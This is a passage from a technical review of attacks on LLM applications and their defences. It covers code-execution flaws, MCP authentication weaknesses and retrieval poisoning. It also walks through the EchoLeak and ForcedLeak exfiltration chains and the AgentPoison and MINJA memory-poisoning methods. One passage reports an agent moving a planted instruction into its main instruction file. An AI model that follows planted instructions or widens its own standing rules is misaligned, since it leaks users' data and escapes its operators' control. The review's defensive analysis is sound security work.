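Query rewriting replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selects only the user's own rows. If customer number 5 gets the shop's model to ask for every address, the rewritten query would be:

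```sql
SELECT address FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5
) AS own_orders
```

Whatever the model writes in the outer query, the inner query returns only that customer's orders. Pedro and colleagues proposed this partly because, they write, database permissions apply only to whole tables. But PostgreSQL, which they used, can also restrict access by row, so a developer could get the same protection without writing a program that parses queries.

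Database permissions would not have stopped the false answer about jobs, because the query was legitimate but returned harmful text. Only the second model detected that attack, and the researchers call this model a partial defence because an attacker could try to fool it too.

### Code execution in LLM frameworks

Many applications let the model write and run programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. If an outsider can choose what the program does, the application has a remote code execution (RCE) vulnerability. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used their tool LLMSmith to look for these vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. They presented the final results at a conference in October 2024.

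LLMSmith starts from functions that run code, such as Python's `exec`, and traces the chain of callers back until it reaches a function that application developers use. If that function accepts a user's question, the question may influence the code that runs. The search is fast because it doesn't track how data moves through the program, but this also meant that the researchers had to check each path by hand.

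Researchers found 51 paths, 44 of which could run arbitrary code. These led to 20 vulnerabilities, one of which others had reported first. The paper's abstract refers to 11 frameworks, but its results show no vulnerabilities in Auto-GPT, so ten were affected. Auto-GPT ran the model's code in a separate container, although other researchers had already found a way out of it.

| What the attacker supplies | Vulnerabilities | Needs the model's cooperation |
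|---|---|---|
| A prompt | 17 | Yes |
| A file that the application loads | 2 | No |
| A request to the framework's programming interface | 1 | No |

For 11 of the 17 prompt-based vulnerabilities, the attacker also had to get the model to disregard its instructions or safety training. Some frameworks were accidentally harder to attack because they placed the user's question inside a long set of instructions, where the attacker's short message had less influence. PandasAI, a tool for analysing tables, deliberately blocked certain words and functions, but the researchers got past this defence with other features of Python.

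#### Attacks on live applications

To find applications that might be affected, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for projects that use any of six vulnerable functions and searched app directories for similar products. They found 51 working candidates, 24 with public source code and 27 without.

A chatbot can give a plausible result for a program it never ran. The researchers therefore first asked each application for results that a model can't reliably produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string. They then tried a harmless system command, a connection to their own server and finally a program that would give them lasting control.

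The attacks succeeded against 17 applications. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. An attacker could take control of the server on 14 of them and get full administrator rights on four. The attacks were demonstrated on products, although some of these were little more than experiments.

The researchers had looked for applications likely to have the flaw, so the 17 successes, a third of the sample, don't show how common it was among LLM applications generally. The sample also included 13 applications that malfunctioned and ten that could not run code. Excluding those 23, the attacks succeeded on 17 of 28. Only two applications were safe because of how they ran code. They ran it in the user's browser, where it could not reach the server.

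An attacker who controls the server can also harm other users. The researchers modified a local copy of one application to record the model-access keys that users typed in. The application still worked normally, so a user would not notice the theft.

#### What developers fixed

Developers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities. Thirteen received CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and six of those scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Developers of eight frameworks replied within a day or two, but patches often took much longer. LlamaIndex fixed one vulnerability, but the researchers then bypassed the fix through a third-party library. Some application developers acted within two hours, while seven reports had received no answer. LangChain, LlamaIndex and the hosting platform Streamlit warned developers about functions that run code.

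Liu and colleagues recommend giving the code as few permissions as possible and isolating it in a sandbox or in the user's browser. They also suggest checking prompts for malicious intent, but this is a weaker defence because many wordings can lead to the same program.

One of the direct flaws was in the part of Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, that checks whether code is valid. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a later flaw in the same part, CVE-2025-3248, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were using. It let attackers run code on a Langflow server without logging in, and exploiting it didn't require a model. Langflow fixed the flaw by requiring a login.

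### Two vulnerabilities from 2025

Attacks that exploit CVE-2025-68664, which LangChain patched in December 2025, can involve the model. LangChain can save its internal objects as text and rebuild them later, using a special marker to distinguish them from ordinary data. It did not escape this marker when it appeared in ordinary data, so on loading, LangChain treated the attacker's data as one of its own objects.

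A prompt injection could get the model to put such data into the extra fields that accompany its answer. If the application later saved and reloaded the answer, LangChain could build an object of the attacker's choice. Under its earlier default settings, it could also fill that object with secrets from the server's environment, such as access keys. An attacker who could write to those fields in another way would not need the model. The patch makes LangChain mark ordinary data properly, limits which objects it will rebuild and, by default, stops it from reading secrets from the environment.

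CVE-2025-6514 is a vulnerability in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients built for local MCP servers to remote ones, and exploiting it does not involve the model. When a remote server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote asks the operating system to open that page. Vulnerable versions of mcp-remote did not check the address first, so a malicious server could send one that contained a command. The security company JFrog, which disclosed the flaw in July 2025, showed that on Windows this let the server run any command on the user's machine. On macOS and Linux, the server could start programs but had less control over them.

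This attack happens while the client is connecting, before the model has seen any tool descriptions, so scanning descriptions for tool poisoning can't stop it. The usual fix is input validation, and version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote patches the flaw.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output, a connection method called STDIO. In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued in *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* that MCP's official software development kits have a systemic vulnerability because of how they handle this command.

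flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog commentary, explains the problem. The kit passes the command to the operating system without checking it. Only after the program has started does the client test whether it is an MCP server. If the test fails, the client reports an error, but the command has already run.

OX Security describes this as remote code execution by design and says it affects the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust software development kits. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes OX's researchers as saying they ran commands on six official services of companies with paying customers. These were demonstrations on the companies' products. Anthropic considers the behaviour expected and says it requires the user's permission.

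Anthropic has a good case when people run MCP on their own computers. The setting is meant to start a program, and someone who can already choose which commands run on a machine gains nothing from the kit. Running the program before confirming that it is an MCP server is also less serious than it sounds, because a program can't prove that until it is running.

The argument from permission is much weaker for online services. Suppose a website for building agents lets customers add an MCP server by typing its start command into a form. The customer gives permission, but the command runs on the website's machine, where it may reach other customers' data. The website's developers should not have accepted the command, but a kit that runs any command by default makes this mistake easy. An operator can protect other customers by offering a fixed list of approved servers or by running each customer's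 server in its own sandbox.

OX's headline refers to more than 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers exposed to "complete takeover". These figures are better read as a measure of how widely people use MCP than as a count of exploitable machines, because automated systems and repeat installations add to any download count, and using one of the kits does not by itself let an outsider choose the command. The researchers quoted by ITPro report ten CVEs, all rated critical or high, after more than 30 disclosures to developers, while Shaikh and Montaruli credit OX with 14. The larger number may include less severe or later CVEs, but neither source explains the difference.

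### Remote servers without a login

A simpler problem is that some remote MCP servers let anyone use them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected systems. It sent each one the protocol's opening message and confirmed that 7,973 were live MCP servers.

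| How clients identify themselves | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to a user's account | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

An attacker can send tool calls to a server in the first row without going through a model. If the shop ran its order server this way, anyone who found its address could look up orders.

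The 40.55% figure doesn't measure how many servers expose private data, since a server that offers only public information may not need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a customer database that a company had intended for internal use. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510, and the usual fix is to require a login or keep the server off the public internet.

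Shaikh and Montaruli cite the same figure as evidence that their scenario, a malicious server running beside honest ones, is realistic. This evidence is weak. Authentication protects a server from unauthorized users, but a malicious server could require a login and still send poisoned descriptions.

### Flaws in the login process

OAuth lets an MCP client use someone's account without learning the password. The process has four main steps:

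1. The client registers with the login server and gives a callback address.
2. The user logs in and approves the client on a web page.
3. The login server sends a one-time code to the callback address.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it includes in later requests.

Desktop clients can't keep a permanent secret, because anyone can inspect the program. A protection called PKCE gives them a temporary one. The client generates a secret at the start, sends only a value calculated from it, and reveals the secret when it exchanges the authorization code for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret.

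MCP servers have to deal with clients they have never seen before, so many let any client register automatically. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that do this and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common were:

| Flaw | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 | 95.8% |
| The server accepts logins without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | 68.1% |
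| The approval page does not show where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| The server accepts a callback address that the client did not register | 28 | 23.5% |

An attacker exploits the most common flaw by registering a client with a callback address on the attacker's own site and sending the victim a link to the real login page. If the victim logs in and approves, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the victim's MCP session. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the login flow and knows the secret. The login server has to restrict which callback addresses it registers.

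One server that allowed this gave coding tools access to records of an application's errors. Another server, which managed projects and database changes, had a different flaw. It passed the callback address through a second login at an outside service without protecting the address from changes. An attacker could replace the address and receive the victim's authorization code. The fix is to keep the address on the server and send only a meaningless reference through the login.

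The researchers demonstrated these attacks on products, but they used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. Their findings led to nine CVE numbers.

The finding that every tested server had a flaw probably overstates the problem. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration and excluded 316 because strict company access controls prevented testing. Those servers may well have been better protected. The paper also reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts by type add up to 335.

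#### What the specification requires

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 version adopted OAuth and required clients to use PKCE, and the June 2025 version required servers to check that a token was meant for them. In the November 2025 version, the preferred way for a client to register was to publish a file about itself at a web address for the login server to read. That version kept automatic registration, in which the login server accepts whatever an anonymous client sends, as a fallback for older software.

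These rules cover how a server should authorise its clients. Up to the November 2025 version, operators could decide whether to require authorisation. Zhou and colleagues want the specification's recommendations on callback addresses and PKCE enforcement to become requirements. They published their study in May 2026, before the 28 July revision, so their figures can't show whether that revision has made servers safer.

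## Planted documents in retrieval systems

An attacker may be able to add a document to a collection that the application searches without a login or a software flaw, for example by posting a review of the shop's lamp. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that the document must then meet. To meet the retrieval condition, it must rank among the $k$ passages closest to the query, where $k$ is the number of passages the application gives the model. To meet the generation condition, its text must change what the model says or does.

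### A worked example with two passages

Suppose the shop's application gives the model two passages per question. A customer's question about her cracked lamp has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The policy on damaged goods is at (0.6, 0.8) and the lamp's manual at (1, 0). All three lists have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products:

$$\text{policy: } 0.8\times0.6+0.6\times0.8=0.96\qquad \text{manual: } 0.8\times1+0.6\times0=0.80$$

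The model receives both passages. Now an attacker posts a review whose embedding, (0.8, 0.6), is the same as the question's. The review scores $0.64+0.36=1.00$, so the top two passages are the review and the policy, and the model no longer receives the manual.

The attack can still fail, because the model also has the genuine policy and may base its answer on that instead. If the attacker posts two such reviews, they displace the policy too, and everything the model retrieves comes from the attacker. Published success rates therefore depend heavily on the number of planted texts relative to $k$, the number of texts retrieved.

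Some systems rank by the dot product, which doesn't divide by the lengths of the lists. A passage at (3, 0) points in the same direction as the manual, but its dot product with the question is 2.4, higher than any other passage's. An attacker's passage can therefore rank first if its list is long enough, even if it points only roughly in the question's direction.

### Corpus poisoning

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied the retrieval condition on its own. Their attacker has a copy of the embedding model and a sample of likely questions $Q$, and looks for the passage $a$ with the highest average dot product:

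$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)\cdot E_p(a')$$

Here $E_q$ and $E_p$ turn questions and passages into embeddings. The search starts from an ordinary passage and swaps one token at a time over 5,000 steps, using the model's gradients to choose replacements. To cover many subjects, the attacker sorts the questions into groups and writes one passage for each.

The researchers added 50 passages to a store of 2.7 million from Natural Questions, a public set of questions people typed into Google. They counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 for a question the attacker had not seen. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of questions with the embedding model Contriever and 18.8% with another, DPR. With 500 planted passages, it succeeded on more than 50% of questions for every model in that test. The passages written for Contriever also worked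 on questions about other subjects, including 94.1% of those in a financial dataset.

The planted documents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on other embedding models and never on BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. An attacker therefore has to know which embedding model the application uses.

Most of these passages are nonsense, so they would rarely steer an answer. When the researchers began each passage with a fixed false claim, the search returned at least one of ten passages for 59.6% of questions, down from 98.1% without the claim. Both figures measure only what the search returns, not how the passages affect answers.

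A small language model could tell the planted passages from genuine text almost perfectly. The planted passages also had unusually long embedding vectors. Capping the length of every passage's vector cut the attack's success from 99.4% to 0.6%, while search accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.4%. The researchers warn that the cap might work less well against an attacker who knows about it and targets a narrower group of questions.

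### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues added the second condition. They build each planted text from two parts. One part steers the answer. GPT-4 writes it in about 30 words and tries again if this part alone doesn't lead a model to the chosen false answer. The other part gets the text retrieved. If the attacker knows nothing about the embedding model, this part is a copy of the target question, since no text is closer to a question than the question itself. An attacker with a copy of the embedding model can optimise this part instead.

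The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. The application also retrieved five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 and copied questions, the success rates were:

| Dataset | Genuine texts in the store | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% |

An attack counted as successful if the system's answer contained the attacker's false answer. A larger store didn't prevent this, and with 21 million Wikipedia passages the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time. The planted texts only have to outrank passages close to the target question, and there are few of those even in a store that large.

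Both parts were necessary on Natural Questions:

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| Steering text only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

These rates are so high because nearly all of the passages the model read were planted (last row), so it had almost nothing genuine to compare them with. The attacks succeeded less often when the application retrieved more than five passages.

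The attacker also has to guess the question, but not its exact wording. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only to 87%. Two RAG designs that also check whether retrieved text is useful still gave the false answer 73% to 87% of the time.

### Documents that look harmless to people

A reader may notice that a PoisonedRAG text is false. In *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead left the visible document correct and hid a short sequence of tokens in it. PDF, HTML and Markdown files can contain text that readers never see but the application extracts with the rest. The attacker places the sequence near the important information so that both end up in the same chunk when the application splits the document.

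The documents were installation guides and medication guides. In one example, a sequence hidden in a document made the model replace a program's download link with the attacker's. The researchers found the sequences, which averaged about 30 tokens, by running a gradient search on the model under attack. The attack succeeded 88.33% of the time on three open models. More than 40% of the successful sequences stopped working when the application combined the question and passages in a very different way.

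They also tested 30 documents on ChatChat, a popular open-source application. In 26 cases the hidden sequence reached the model, and in 20 it changed the answer. The researchers set up this copy of ChatChat and chose its model, so the test is best classed as a laboratory demonstration, like the two earlier studies.

An application can stop this version of the attack, which relies on invisible text, by indexing only the text a reader would see on the page.

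### Whether the early rates held

Three later laboratory studies repeated PoisonedRAG's method with copied questions. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) allowed each attack only one planted text per question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) added two steps common in commercial systems: splitting documents into chunks, then passing the closest chunks to a reranker, a model that reads the question and each chunk together and scores how well they match.

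| Study | Set-up on Natural Questions | Success of PoisonedRAG's method |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five planted texts, five retrieved | 97% |
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues | Standard store | 62% |
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues | Store with more correct passages added | 11% |
| Qian | One planted text, Llama 2 | 48.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | Simple search, GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Nie and colleagues | Chunking and reranking, GPT-4o | 13.3% |

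The early rates did not hold for the original texts once the set-up became less favourable to the attacker. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Qian had GPT-4 judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim, which is stricter than checking for a string of words. In Nie and colleagues' simple search, 32.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained the correct answer and 88.2% contained the false one, so at least a fifth contained both.

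The fall to 13.3% is surprisingly large. Nie and colleagues explain that chunking breaks up the planted text and that rerankers prefer passages that answer the question on their own. But texts as short as Zou and colleagues' would fit in one 512-character chunk, the largest size tested, and they answer the question directly. Another group should repeat this test before anyone relies on a reranker for protection.

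Attackers can also adapt to chunking and reranking. Nie and colleagues wrote new planted texts that make the full claim in every chunk, and optimised them against a reranker similar to the victim's. These texts succeeded about 89% to 96% of the time across three datasets and six models with both steps in place. Without the reranker in the optimisation, success on GPT-4o fell from 92.2% to 55.8%, so the attack relied heavily on knowledge of typical rerankers.

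*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes another adapted attack, CorruptRAG, which needs one planted text per question. The text presents the false answer as a correction of outdated information, to make the model more likely to use it than the genuine passages. In Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark, one version of CorruptRAG succeeded 88% of the time on the standard store and 50% after they added correct passages. The other version's success rate fell from 89% to 14%.

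In Qian's own attack, the planted text reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions, but the model endorsed the false answer for only 57.5%.

The tests are weak evidence about the latest models. Qian tested Llama 2 and other models of its generation, and the newest model that Nie and colleagues tested was Qwen3-Max, from 2025. A newer model may be better at noticing that two passages disagree, but it will find no disagreement if every passage it receives comes from the attacker.

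### False answers and harmful actions

Nearly all of these rates measure how often a system gives false answers, and none measures harmful actions. Zou and colleagues attacked an agent, with success rates of 52% to 72%, but it could only search for documents and give an answer. A false answer can do damage only if a person acts on it, as when a customer follows a link to malware.

Planted text can make the application itself do harm only if the model follows it as an instruction and the application allows the harmful action. A text that reliably makes a model answer that the lamp's warranty lasts ten years might never make it email an address list, so the 97% success rate for false answers can't be used to estimate the success rate for data theft. The best evidence that planted documents can cause theft comes from two product demonstrations in 2025.

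### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability that let an outsider steal information from Copilot by sending an employee an email. The employee did not need to click a link or open the email. Microsoft rated it critical.

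The attack had to get past a different obstacle at each step:

1. **Entry.** The attacker emails the employee. Microsoft had a classifier that looks for planted instructions, so Aim worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
2. **Retrieval.** The email has to rank highly for a question the attacker can't see. Aim suggested a long email with sections on many likely subjects, such as staff onboarding and leave. Copilot stores the sections as separate chunks, which puts the attacker's text close to many different questions.
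3. **Instruction.** The employee later asks about one of these subjects. The model reads the email alongside internal material and follows the instruction to put the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image.
4. **Exit.** Copilot removed outside links from its answers but missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's browser would load images only from approved addresses, so Aim routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch an outside page. The browser loaded the image automatically, and the information reached the attacker's server.

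Copilot acted as a confused deputy for the attacker. It did not break any access rule when it gathered this information, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files.

Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. It said that no customers had been affected and that it was adding more layers of protection, but gave few details of what it had changed. EchoLeak showed that such a theft was possible in a major product, but Aim did not report how often the attack worked.

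### ForcedLeak: from a web form to a leak in Salesforce Agentforce

In September 2025 the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. The attack enters through a public web form. Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, which turns each completed form into a record of a possible customer.

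Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which has room for thousands of words. The record stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent to look at it and reply to the enquiry. The agent read the description, looked up other people's contact details, and included them in the address of an image. Loading the image sent the details to the researchers' server.

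Salesforce also restricted which sites its pages could contact, but one domain on its approved list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. The restriction worked as designed but still let the data out because nobody had checked who owned the approved domains.

In ForcedLeak, the employee asked for the specific record that contained the attacker's text, so the text was certain to reach the model. This made the attack easier than EchoLeak in one respect. The record wasn't selected by ranking embeddings, so no improvement to a search system would have prevented the attack.

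Salesforce took back the expired domain. On 8 September it began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce, so that an agent's output could no longer send data anywhere else. This blocks the route Noma used to send data out. An agent that reads a malicious record could still follow the record's instructions in other ways, such as by giving the employee false information.

### Controlling who can add documents

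If an attacker can't get text into the document store, neither condition matters. The shop could keep reviews out of the collection that its assistant searches for policies, or accept documents only from named employees. The assistant would lose some useful information, but it doesn't need reviews to answer questions about returns. A mail assistant can't exclude outside text as easily, since much of what people want to ask about comes from outside.

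Human review is a weaker control. In a small study by Qian with 150 passages, people asked to imagine a review judged that 78% of the planted passages would probably survive it, compared with 12% of nonsense passages made by Zhong and colleagues' method.

The owner can also add more genuine passages that state the correct answer, as Zhang, Xin and colleagues did when they reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%. The shop could repeat its returns policy in several help pages, for example, but it would have to do the same for every fact an attacker might want to change. CorruptRAG's 50% success rate shows that some attacks still get through.

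### Permission checks at retrieval time

An application can filter out passages that the current user isn't allowed to read before it ranks the rest. Ordinary code does the filtering, so a planted instruction can't override it. Pedro and colleagues apply the same principle to a database by rewriting queries.

Such a check limits both what a misled model can reveal and whom an attacker can reach. If one customer uploads a malicious file to a private folder, no other customer's question will retrieve it. But the check doesn't block text planted in a public review, which anyone can read. It would not have stopped EchoLeak either, because the employee had permission to read everything involved. An application can reduce that risk by searching only the sources a task needs, so that a question about an outside email doesn't bring in confidential files.

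### Comparing answers across passages

The application can also have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers by majority vote. If one of five passages is planted and the other four give the correct answer, the correct answer wins. In PoisonedRAG's original set-up, all five answers could be the attacker's. In the shop, only one genuine passage may state the returns policy, so a single planted review would produce a tie.

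Qian combined this method with reranking and with hybrid search, which ranks passages by shared words as well as by embeddings. Together they reduced the attack's success rate to 25.6%, compared with 54.8–57.5% without them, but answers took six times as long. The strongest combination reduced the rate to 21.3%.

Nie and colleagues tested four published defences against their adapted attack. On GPT-4o and Natural Questions, the results were:

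| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.2% |
| InstructRAG | The model writes out reasons for using each source | 84.1% |
| SeCon-RAG | Filters passages by meaning, then looks for conflicts | 78.4% |
| AstuteRAG | Weighs passages against what the model already knows | 73.1% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters of similar passages, then resolves conflicts | 69.0% |

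Across all the models and datasets, at least 65% of the attacks still worked. A company's own policies are also hard for AstuteRAG to handle, because a model has no prior knowledge of them.

### Detecting planted passages

A detector scores each retrieved passage and blocks those that look suspicious. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that such detectors had "negligible impact" on most attacks, although many papers report nearly perfect results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) offer an explanation for the difference in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. PoisonedRAG's code puts a copy of the target question at the start of every planted text, and a detector can learn to look for that copy. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they examined used such texts.

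They deleted the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG texts and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the texts for their target questions, but the share that the RAGuard detector missed rose from 19% to 76%. Zou and colleagues' application had retrieved only about half of its planted texts without the question, so the benefit of including it probably depends on the search system. Short length can also unintentionally make planted texts easier to detect. The first stage of TrustRAG missed none of a set of short medical texts, but it missed 82.7% after Kumar and Sahaym padded them with shuffled words to the length of genuine ones.

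Detectors also block genuine passages, and 12 of the 21 evaluations did not report how often this happens at the setting a company would use. Kumar and Sahaym measured it on four collections, using an ordinary processor:

| Detector | What it looks for | Genuine passages blocked | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Improbable text | 0.3% | 0.5 s |
| RAGuard | Uneven text or unusual similarity to the question | 9.8% | 0.5 s |
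| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of similar passages | 24.4% | 0.1 s |
| Contradiction check | Passages that disagree | 42.0% | 7.3 s |

If RAGuard's mistakes are independent, an application that retrieves five genuine passages will lose at least one of them for about 40% of questions ($1-0.902^5$). The perplexity filter blocks almost no genuine passages, but it missed all the original PoisonedRAG texts on Natural Questions because GPT-4 had written them in normal English.

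These results come from the researchers' own versions of the detectors, which may differ from the originals. The researchers tested the detector they built themselves just as strictly, and an attacker who knew how it worked got 97.7% of planted texts past it. A company that wants to use a detector should test it on the company's own documents, with planted texts that don't contain the copied question, and count the genuine passages the detector wrongly rejects.

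## Planted entries in an assistant's long-term memory

An attacker who can't add documents to a collection may still get text into an assistant's long-term memory, because the assistant writes its own notes. If an attacker's email or review influences what the shop's assistant saves, the attacker's text can stay in memory after the conversation ends.

### How a note gets in and comes back

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two operations. If $M_t$ is the content of memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the record of that session and $x_t$ is the user's request, then

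$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

The write path, $U$, updates the memory from the session record when a session ends. That record includes tool results, so it can include an attacker's text. The read path, $\rho$, selects the notes $c_t$ that the model receives with the next request.

Some applications save a note when the user asks, some give the model a memory tool and let it choose when to save, and some have a program summarise every session. Outside text gets into memory most easily when saving is automatic, because an attacker doesn't have to get the model to save it.

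Applications also differ in how they retrieve notes. An application can load certain notes into every session or search for the notes closest to the request, much as a retrieval system ranks passages. In the experiments in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), notes that the application always loads reached the model every time, while notes that it had to search for reached the model only about half the time.

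A note saved to memory often carries more authority than its source did. When an email first arrives, the model can identify the sender as a stranger. The note saved from it may record only that the customer wants refund letters copied to a certain address. In the next session, that note appears among the customer's real preferences, without the email for comparison. A model can also give a note more authority on its own. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction to install an outdated software package in one of a coding agent's reference files. GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, but it moved the instruction into the main instruction file, which the agent loads at the start of every session.

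### Harm that comes later

In an ordinary indirect injection, the malicious email and the harmful action are in the same log. When the email plants a note in the assistant's memory, the action can come weeks later, and someone may have deleted the email by then. The later log contains an innocent request, a stored note and a valid tool call. To trace the attack, an investigator has to work out which note influenced the call, which session the note came from, and what the assistant had read in that session.

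The user may see no reason to investigate. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that changes who receives a travel reimbursement. The agent saves the change as a standing rule, and in a later session it writes a complete and tidy expense summary that names the wrong company.

A laboratory demonstration with made-up business records tested 288 such cases on four combinations of agent and model. Among the indirect injections that the agents had saved, 59% to 76% changed the later decision. Averaged over the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no odd behaviour in 55.7% of the eligible cases. These rates exclude cases where the agent saved nothing. The first task also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which makes saving a rule more natural than a simple request for a summary would.

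### AgentPoison

Some agents store past requests and their solutions in memory, retrieve the ones closest to each new request, and imitate them. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can add a few records to such a memory. Each planted record pairs a normal request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful solution.

The attacker wants the search to return these records whenever a request contains the trigger, and never otherwise. A search program therefore looks for a trigger $x$ that moves any request to an otherwise empty region of embedding space. Let $E(q\oplus x)$ be the embedding of request $q$ with the trigger added, $Q$ a sample of requests, and $c_1,\dots,c_N$ the centres of the clusters that ordinary requests form. The program minimises a weighted sum of

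$$L_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus x)-c_n\|,\qquad L_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\|E(q\oplus x)-\bar E(x)\|$$

where $\bar E(x)$ is the average embedding of the requests with the trigger. Lowering $L_{\text{uni}}$ pushes those requests away from the ordinary ones, and lowering $L_{\text{cpt}}$ packs them together. The planted records contain the same trigger, so they lie in the same place. Two further conditions keep the trigger readable and make sure that the retrieved records lead the model to the harmful action.

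The researchers tested three agents in a laboratory demonstration, each with two language models and two kinds of embedding model. Averaged over those four set-ups, the results were:

| Agent | Planted records | Share of store | Search returned only planted records | Harmful end result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (autonomous driving) | 20 of about 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| ReAct (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 4 of about 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
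| EHRAgent (health records) | 2 of about 700 | 0.3% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74%. The paper's abstract claims an attack success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. Only the average retrieval rate, 81.2%, matches the claimed success rate. The rate of harmful end results averaged 62.6%, and more than 0.1% of the health-record agent's store was poisoned.

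Even 62.6% probably overstates the effect of the planted records. In one of the ReAct set-ups, the search returned only planted records for 1.2% of questions under an older attack called BadChain, and the agent never produced the planted action, yet the harmful-result rate was still 45.1%. Much of that must come from the agent's ordinary mistakes, and AgentPoison's rate on the same task presumably includes them.

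The attack is also demanding, because the attacker needs write access to the store and a way to get the trigger into a victim's request. A public source such as Wikipedia could provide the write access. The attacker also needs a copy of an embedding model, though not necessarily the victim's, because triggers found using one model often worked on others.

### MINJA

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account. Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patients, and the attacker wants every question about patient A to return patient B's data:

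1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a few sentences claiming that A's data is now stored under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, reasons that it should look up B, and does so. The application saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter claim. The search returns the earlier record, and the agent imitates its reasoning.
4. After several rounds, the question contains no claim at all, but the saved reasoning still switches to B.
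5. Another user asks about patient A. The question closely resembles the planted ones, so the agent retrieves them and looks up the wrong patient.

The agent itself wrote the harmful part of each record, and the final questions looked innocent. In laboratory demonstrations on three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents then produced the planted reasoning in response to 76.8% of the victims' questions. The second rate ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patient numbers to 98.9% when it made a shopping agent buy a different product.

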